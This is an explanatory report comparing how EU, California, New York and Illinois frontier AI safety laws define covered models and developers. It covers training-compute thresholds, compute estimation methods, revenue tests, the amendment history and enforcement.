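# Frontier models and catastrophic risk: differing definitions in EU, California and New York AI safety law

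## The laws and the terms they use

Frontier AI safety laws require large developers of the most capable AI models to document how they assess and manage severe risks from those models, and then to follow that document. At the end of 2026 there are four such laws: the chapter on general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four share this core duty, but they differ in which models and developers it covers and which harms the document must address.

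*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine such laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It found broad agreement on how to govern a model but much less on which models, risks and kinds of harm to cover, with the EU covering more of each than any American state. As of June 2026, when the analysis ends, Congress had passed no comparable law, and the White House was asking for a light federal statute that would override state laws.

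### Compute, foundation models and frameworks

An AI model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training means adjusting those numbers over and over until the model's outputs are good, and every adjustment costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, counted in single operations, or FLOP. The state laws draw their line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU draws its line at 10^25, a tenth as much. For a sense of scale, ten thousand chips each doing 10^15 operations a second without a pause would pass the EU line in about twelve days and the state line in a little under four months. (CSIS glosses FLOPs as operations per second, which is how engineers rate a chip's speed. The laws count the running total.)

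Legislators worry about what a model can do, and training compute tracks that only roughly, since a well-designed model can do more with less compute. But a developer can plan how much compute to use before training starts. California wants its definitions to be similarly predictable. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check.

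These laws classify models by their generality as well as the compute used to train them. In the state laws, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foundation models are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU's term is general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* defines by "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks. The two terms cover much the same models. The large language models behind today's chatbots and agents meet both definitions, while a program that only reads X-rays meets neither. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the EU's top category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

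A safety framework is a document in which a developer typically names the dangerous abilities it looks for, such as competent help with a biological weapon. The developer also sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which it will act, and describes the tests and safeguards that go with that level. The document's name is "frontier AI framework" in the state laws and "Safety and Security Framework" in the EU's Code of Practice. The leading companies were publishing such documents before any law required them to, but the California legislature complained in SB 53's opening findings that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

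None of the four laws fixes the capability thresholds. The developer chooses them, and in California and New York the attorney general can then sue it for breaking its own framework. John Bailey defends this design in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to track. However, a developer that commits to little in its framework has few commitments it can be sued for breaking. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that neither statute explicitly requires any specific test.

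### The European Union

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates uses of AI, but one chapter regulates general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

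Nobody could enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the first year. During that time, the Commission's AI Office collected information from providers and held what the European Commission (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National regulators have no role in this enforcement because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The office may not have enough staff for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's projected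 staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few broad phrases and does not explicitly require a framework. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary document that most of the relevant providers have signed, turns those phrases into specific commitments, including writing a Safety and Security Framework and following it. The Act lets providers rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. However, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the AI Act.

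That amending act took effect on 27 July 2026, and its best-known provisions postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It does not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. In the general-purpose chapter, the Omnibus rewrites only one paragraph, Article 56(6). The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, whereas previously it could approve the code by a formal implementing act. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the duties, are unchanged since 2024, and the Commission keeps its power to change the compute threshold.

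Another part of the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. A developer with both a model and a chatbot built on it will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both.

### The three states

**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. They must write and publish a framework covering ten listed topics, comply with it and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks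 from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general enforces the duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but do not need a framework.

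**New York's amended RAISE Act** (Responsible AI Safety and Education) applies from 1 January 2027. It reproduces California's definitions and its ten framework topics almost word for word, with one small difference. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no legal effect, but writing a framework to the stricter wording takes little extra work and removes the doubt.

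The laws differ more in administration and enforcement than in their definitions. New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Large frontier developers pay for the office and must file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, a period that can start once the developer has grounds to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower provisions and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

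**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York, and the penalties match New York's. The state's emergency management agency administers the law and the attorney general enforces it. From 2028, Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, whereas California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors.

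### New York's two texts

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. By then, she had agreed with legislators on changes that they would pass in the new year, a common New York procedure known as a chapter amendment. The changes came in March 2026 as S8828. The bill repeals all of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the December text had created, and replaces it with a new article of the same number and name.

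The first text used quite different tests. CSIS reports that a model had to meet a compute cost threshold of at least $100 million as well as the 10^26 operations threshold. A second tier covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, if their compute cost at least $5 million. The casualty figure was 100, compared with more than 50 in the current law. The first text defined large developers by how much they had spent on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment replaced that definition with the $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

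Many published comparisons of the American laws still describe the first text of New York's RAISE Act, whose definitions were never enforced. A comparison's date doesn't reliably show which text it covers. Gluck, for instance, presents her chart as covering the law Hochul signed in December, but it follows the replacement text because she worked from A 9449, the Assembly's version of the amending bill. The quickest check is to look at the penalties, because a comparison that gives $10 million and $30 million is out of date. CSIS describes the amended RAISE Act correctly in most places but says SB 53 applies from January 2027, which is a year late.

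### Three questions, in order

Under each of the four laws, whether a company has duties depends first on whether the law covers the model, and then on whether it covers the company. The harms that the law counts determine what the company's framework must address.

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Europe and across the United States. The model exceeds every law's compute threshold. Under the state laws, the company is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to make it a large one, so it has to produce transparency and incident reports but not a framework. The EU has no revenue test, so the company has the full set of systemic-risk duties there. If its revenue grows to $2 billion, it will also need a framework in all three states once each law applies. If it had used only 5 × 10^25 operations to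 train the model, the EU duties would still apply but the state laws would not.

If this developer fears that someone could use its model to manipulate voters on a large scale, its framework must address that risk, because the EU's Code of Practice treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk. The state laws treat such manipulation as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if the model's conduct is of a kind the laws list. Election manipulation will rarely meet either condition.

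A framework for use under all four laws therefore has to state which models it applies to, which company it binds and which harms its thresholds are meant to catch. A framework whose scope starts at 10^26 operations would leave out models that the EU covers, even if it described the harms very well.

The table gives the tests as they stand in December 2026. The revenue row shows the line above which a state requires a framework.

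| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption the provider can contest); the Commission can also designate models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Revenue** | No test | Above $500 million a year, with affiliates | Above $500 million a year, with affiliates | Above $500 million a year |
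| **Casualties** | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident |
| **Damage** | No figure | More than $1 billion in property damage from one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage from one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
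| **Kinds of harm** | Large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of developer or user | Same as California | Virtually identical to California |
| **Duty applies from** | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for the framework; 1 January 2027 for the act itself |

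## Deciding whether a model is covered

The EU, California and New York all start from a model's training compute. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be covered, but the provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also add models that used less. California and New York set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, and officials cannot exempt a particular model above it or add one below it.

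### The EU's tests

Under EU law, the test is whether a model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it has systemic risk. To be general-purpose under the AI Act, a model must show generality, perform many tasks competently, and be able to form part of many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

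That definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission supplied one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large data set, and one of the Act's recitals treats models of that size as general.

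The 10^23 figure is only indicative. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that used 10^24 operations and produces text, but is too narrow to be general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

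Passing 10^23 operations triggers only the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content. Heavier duties apply if the model has systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if the Commission designates it or if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes, a model is still presumed to have such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

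**Notification.** Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 operations, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. A notification can therefore be due months before there is a model to test. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute for the rest of the model's life, because later training can take the total over the threshold.

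**Rebuttal.** The provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. It does not count safeguards at this stage, reasoning that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

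A rebuttal's chances depend on when the provider makes it, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations used about a fortieth of that, so its provider has a much better case today than in 2023, when the model would have been close to the frontier.

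**Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this power exists because a smaller model may still pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks).

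The duties of a designated model's provider start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A provider that doesn't notify the Commission when its model passes 10^25 floating-point operations in training is worse off, because its duties date from the day the model passed that threshold and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify.

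A model below 10^25 operations may still be covered, even without a designation. Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure is only one way to establish them. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators, though, a provider has to notify it only because of compute, either the model's own total or the amount used to modify a systemic-risk model. A developer that matches the leading models with 9 × 10^24 operations would not have to notify the Commission, but it would be unwise to assume that Article 55's duties cannot apply.

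### The states' fixed line

California's statute, as AGORA reproduces it, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Neither text has a procedure for designating a model below this threshold or exempting one above it. Both definitions therefore include a disappointing model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but exclude one trained with 9 × 10^25, even if the latter could help someone build a weapon.

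California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the act's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need additional legislation. For now, the act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

The state laws also have no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification. Each developer works out for itself whether a training run will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross it, so a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day of training. This gives developers the early certainty that California wanted. Outsiders are much less certain which developers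 are covered, because they usually have to guess how much compute was used.

### What counts toward the total

After pre-training a model, the developer usually fine-tunes it on smaller, selected data sets and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers also train helper models, use models to write training data (synthetic data), and run experiments, some of which fail.

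The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. The state definition, a single sentence, includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

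| Compute spent on | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** | Counts | Counts |
| **Fine-tuning by the developer** | Counts | Counts |
| **Reinforcement learning: updating the weights** | Counts | Counts |
| **Reinforcement learning: generating the attempts** | Not named, but the general rule suggests that it counts | Not named separately from reinforcement learning |
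| **Synthetic data that is not public** | Counts, including discarded samples | Not addressed |
| **Synthetic data that is public** | Does not count | Not addressed |
| **Failed experiments** | Do not count if they helped only through lessons that people learned | Not addressed |
| **Evaluations and red-teaming** | Do not count | Not addressed |
| **Helper models, such as reward models** | Do not count | Not addressed |
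| **Training the larger model used in distillation** | Does not count | Not addressed |

The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 samples counts, since the developer needed them all to find those ten. The compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

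The guidelines exempt exploratory research, and experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. They do not mention failed training runs by name, but the same reasoning applies to an abandoned pre-training run if the developer keeps only the lessons. If a run crashes and the developer resumes from saved weights, the compute that produced those weights should count because it contributed to the final model.

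The guidelines also do not name rollouts, the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. This gap is larger because rollouts can take a lot of compute. Counting them is the safer reading, because the general rule covers compute that contributes to capabilities, and a rollout closely resembles a synthetic sample that the developer generates and then either uses or discards.

The wording in California and New York leaves more open than the EU's rules, because it lists what the compute total "shall include" without ruling out other items. A developer could reasonably argue either that generating private training data is part of training a model or that it is separate preparation. A developer near 10^26 operations would do well to record each category separately and apply the EU's rules to the items the states leave out. It needs those records for the EU anyway, and is unlikely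 to understate its total this way.

The laws also differ slightly in which operations they count. California and New York count operations on both integers and floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission counts each of these equally, however precisely the numbers are stored, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

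### Estimating the number

The guidelines describe two methods. In the hardware method, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission applies it to a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

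The architecture method works from the model's design. For a large language model of the usual kind, it comes down to

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, on which the model trains. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all.

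The formula in the guidelines uses total parameters and applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, using the number of active parameters gives a better estimate, since the inactive ones are used in almost no arithmetic. This follows from the Commission's more general version of the method, which counts the operations in each pass through the model.

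Suppose a developer pre-trains a mixture-of-experts model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is seven times the EU's threshold and about three quarters of the states', so only the EU's rules cover the model. If the model had 2 × 10^12 total parameters and the developer used that number by mistake, the estimate would be 3.6 × 10^26, well over the states' threshold.

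The developer then uses another 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. This raises the total to 1.12 × 10^26, so the model also becomes a frontier model in California and New York. If the developer planned this stage from the start, it was already a frontier developer when pre-training began.

The model crosses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations only if rollouts, the attempts it generates during reinforcement learning, count toward the total. If the developer generates nine tokens of rollouts for every token it trains on, generating them takes about three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute, or 3 × 10^25 operations. Without them, the total would be 8.2 × 10^25. The phrase "computing for … reinforcement learning" seems broad enough to include rollouts, but the statutes do not settle the question.

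The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, an estimate of 1.12 × 10^26 means the true figure could be anywhere between 7.8 × 10^25 and 1.46 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU's threshold, but the California and New York threshold falls inside it, and the state laws contain no margin of error. An estimate that is accurate enough for the EU may therefore be too imprecise to settle whether the state laws cover the model.

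### Models built on other models

When a provider keeps developing its own model, EU law treats the result as the same model. The European Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The provider therefore adds the compute used in later development to the model's existing total.

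The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses adapt existing models and that small changes should not unduly burden them. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

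For the model in the example above, a third is about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. If the modifying company does not know how much compute the original used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the limit in the example. Fine-tuners therefore have a good reason to ask the original provider how much compute it used. Those who exceed the limit on a systemic-risk model become providers of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

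A model can also cross the EU's 10^25 threshold through the combined training of two companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 4 × 10^24. The second company has used half the original compute, which is enough to make it a provider. Under the guidelines' annex, the compute used to produce existing weights counts toward a model built from them, so the second company's model totals 1.2 × 10^25.

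The state laws have no one-third rule, so it is less clear how they would treat such a case. A frontier model's total computing power includes both the original training run and the changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The most natural reading is that a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used that much computing power.

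Under that reading, a model might count as a frontier model in California and New York without having a frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 6 × 10^25, the finished model has passed 10^26, but neither company has used that much. Attributing the original run to the second company would avoid this, but then anyone who fine-tuned a large open model, even slightly, could become a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would clearly be a provider, since its modification used as much compute as the original.

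**Distillation**, or training a small model on a large one's outputs, can give the small model much of the large one's ability with far less compute. New York's first text had a separate tier for distilled models, but the New York State Senate's replacement text does not, and California's act never did. A distilled model is now a frontier model in either state only if it passes 10^26 operations in its own right.

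When a student model is trained on a larger teacher model's outputs, the EU leaves out the compute that trained the teacher but can count the compute that generated the outputs, as synthetic data. Suppose a student with 7 × 10^10 parameters trains on 10^13 tokens. Its own training uses 4.2 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU's threshold. If a teacher with 4 × 10^11 active parameters generated all those tokens, and the data is not public, generating them took about 8 × 10^24 more operations, at two per active parameter for each token. The total is 1.22 × 10^25, so the student is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to notify first.

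### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws apply more broadly to internal models than the EU's law does. They define a frontier model by how the developer trained it, regardless of whether it has been released. Catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally. However, the duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than developing or evaluating it.

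In the EU, the duties depend on placing a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to others in the Union as part of a business, whether free or for payment. Offering the model through an app, website or programming interface counts, as does posting it for download. A developer based outside the EU is covered if its model reaches the Union. If another company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the original developer is still the provider unless it has clearly excluded the Union market.

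The European Commission also treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market. This applies when the use is "essential" to what the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans to Europeans would probably meet this test, but a laboratory that kept a new model for pure research would not.

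An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot is a difficult case. The company could say that the model is a research tool, while the Commission could say that the chatbot now depends on it. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and give no test for "essential". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and prototyping models before they reach the market, so a model trained with 10^27 operations could be outside the EU's rules while a state requires its developer to manage its risks.

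This exclusion is less helpful to a developer that plans to release its model. The Commission expects providers to notify it as soon as they know that a model intended for the market will pass 10^25 FLOP, and to assess risks throughout the model's life, starting with pre-training.

### How many models exceed each line

No regulator has published a full list of covered models, and developers often keep their compute secret. The best public figures are estimates that soon become outdated.

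Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, in a list covering releases up to mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached that threshold. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Many well-known models of the time were between the two thresholds, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25.

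Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in spending, hardware and the number of new models to project about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive one 80. It projects a median of more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 foundation models above the EU's 10^25 line by the end of 2028. By May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed the much lower 10^23 line.

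Epoch AI's projections count new training runs, not later versions built on the same run. This is close to the Commission's approach to a provider's own models. A count of 30 frontier models could therefore cover many more product names.

Outside estimates of training compute can be too imprecise to show whether a model is covered. When a developer publishes too little about its training, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, it gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which is clearly above the EU's threshold but extends both below and above the states' threshold.

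The difference between the EU and state compute thresholds matters most for models behind the frontier. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a pace at which it grows tenfold in about 17 months. The leading developers' newest models will usually exceed both thresholds. Smaller models and those from less wealthy developers are the ones likely to be covered only in the EU.

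### Whether compute still tracks capability

Laws most commonly define frontier models by compute, according to the think tank Third Way. Critics argue that compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do, and Grok 4 is one of their better examples. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability, since they perform better by using more compute when they answer, which does not count as training. For this reason, Epoch AI does not infer such models' training compute from their scores.

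A legal threshold has to separate the leading models from the thousands that pose little risk, but it doesn't have to rank the leading models. Compute still separates the two groups fairly well. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores support this. Excluding reasoning models, they are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish 10^24 operations from 10^26 but not 8 × 10^25 from 1.2 × 10^26. Any rule based on compute will therefore be somewhat arbitrary near its threshold.

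The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable test at present. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily before training starts. Benchmark scores would measure ability more directly, and the Act allows the Commission to add them. But a developer has no scores until it has a model to test, and it might put little effort into testing if a high score brought new legal duties.

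The criticism applies more strongly to the state laws. Claude Opus 4 seems to have performed about as well as Grok 4, but may have used fewer than 10^26 operations, based on Epoch AI's range. If so, one of the best models of its time was not a frontier model under the states' definition. Both models are well above the EU's lower threshold, and the Commission could designate a model that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^25 operations.

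The EU has the opposite problem of covering too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models were likely to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months, and called the threshold outdated. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to MLex. Providers can get some relief by rebutting their model's classification, but each has to make its own case and comply in the meantime.

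A higher threshold would suit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models, but it would fit the risks less well. The ability to help make a biological weapon is no less dangerous once better models exist, and developers can reach it with less compute as training methods improve. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exempt many ordinary models from the systemic-risk duties. But the presumption would also no longer cover efficient models that have dangerous abilities and fall below the threshold, so the Commission would have to find them itself.

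## Deciding whether a company is covered

The California and New York laws require the developer of a covered model to have a safety framework only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU imposes its full systemic-risk duties on providers of any size.

### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

A frontier developer can be any person that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In the New York State Senate's published text of the amended RAISE Act, "person" includes individuals, companies and any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that plan a training run together and each supply half the compute could therefore count as one frontier developer in New York. Government agencies do not fit the definition.

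A company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank that runs its customer service on a frontier model has no duties under these laws, and neither does the cloud company that hosts the model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* advises companies that retrain such models to check whether the law then covers them, which depends mainly on how much compute they add.

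A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that also passes the revenue test. The table compares the duties of the two groups in California and New York.

| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency report with each new frontier model** | Basic facts: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
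| **Reports of critical safety incidents** | Yes | Yes |
| **No false or misleading statements** | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about compliance with the developer's own framework |
| **Safety framework** | No | Write, publish, follow and review every year |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | No | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which in New York the regulator must agree to |
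| **Protection for employees who report dangers** | California only | California only, with an anonymous internal channel as well |
| **Registration and fees** | No | New York only |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed. New York's text imposes the same duty. Some summaries of the laws overlook smaller developers. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models from developers with $500 million in revenue, and Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers alone.

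Enforcement against smaller developers is much weaker. New York's penalty section lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework. A smaller developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but the section sets no penalty. California's penalties for reporting failures and false statements also apply only to large developers. A prosecutor might still use a general law, such as one against deceptive business practices, because New York's act leaves duties under other laws in place.

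### The revenue test

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is what a company takes in before subtracting costs, so a laboratory that loses money can still be large. The revenue need not come from AI or from customers in the state. Neither act defines gross revenue further, which could matter to a company near the threshold that sells through a partner, because it might count either the customer's whole payment or only the share it receives.

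An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Control can be direct or run through intermediaries. California's definition is the same in the text that AGORA reproduces. A developer therefore has to add the revenue of its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies to its own, so it cannot avoid the test by putting its AI research into a separate company.

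Neither act defines control. A majority shareholder plainly controls a start-up, but an investor with 30 percent of the shares and a board seat may not. If that investor is a technology company with $100 billion in revenue, whether it controls the start-up determines whether the start-up needs a framework.

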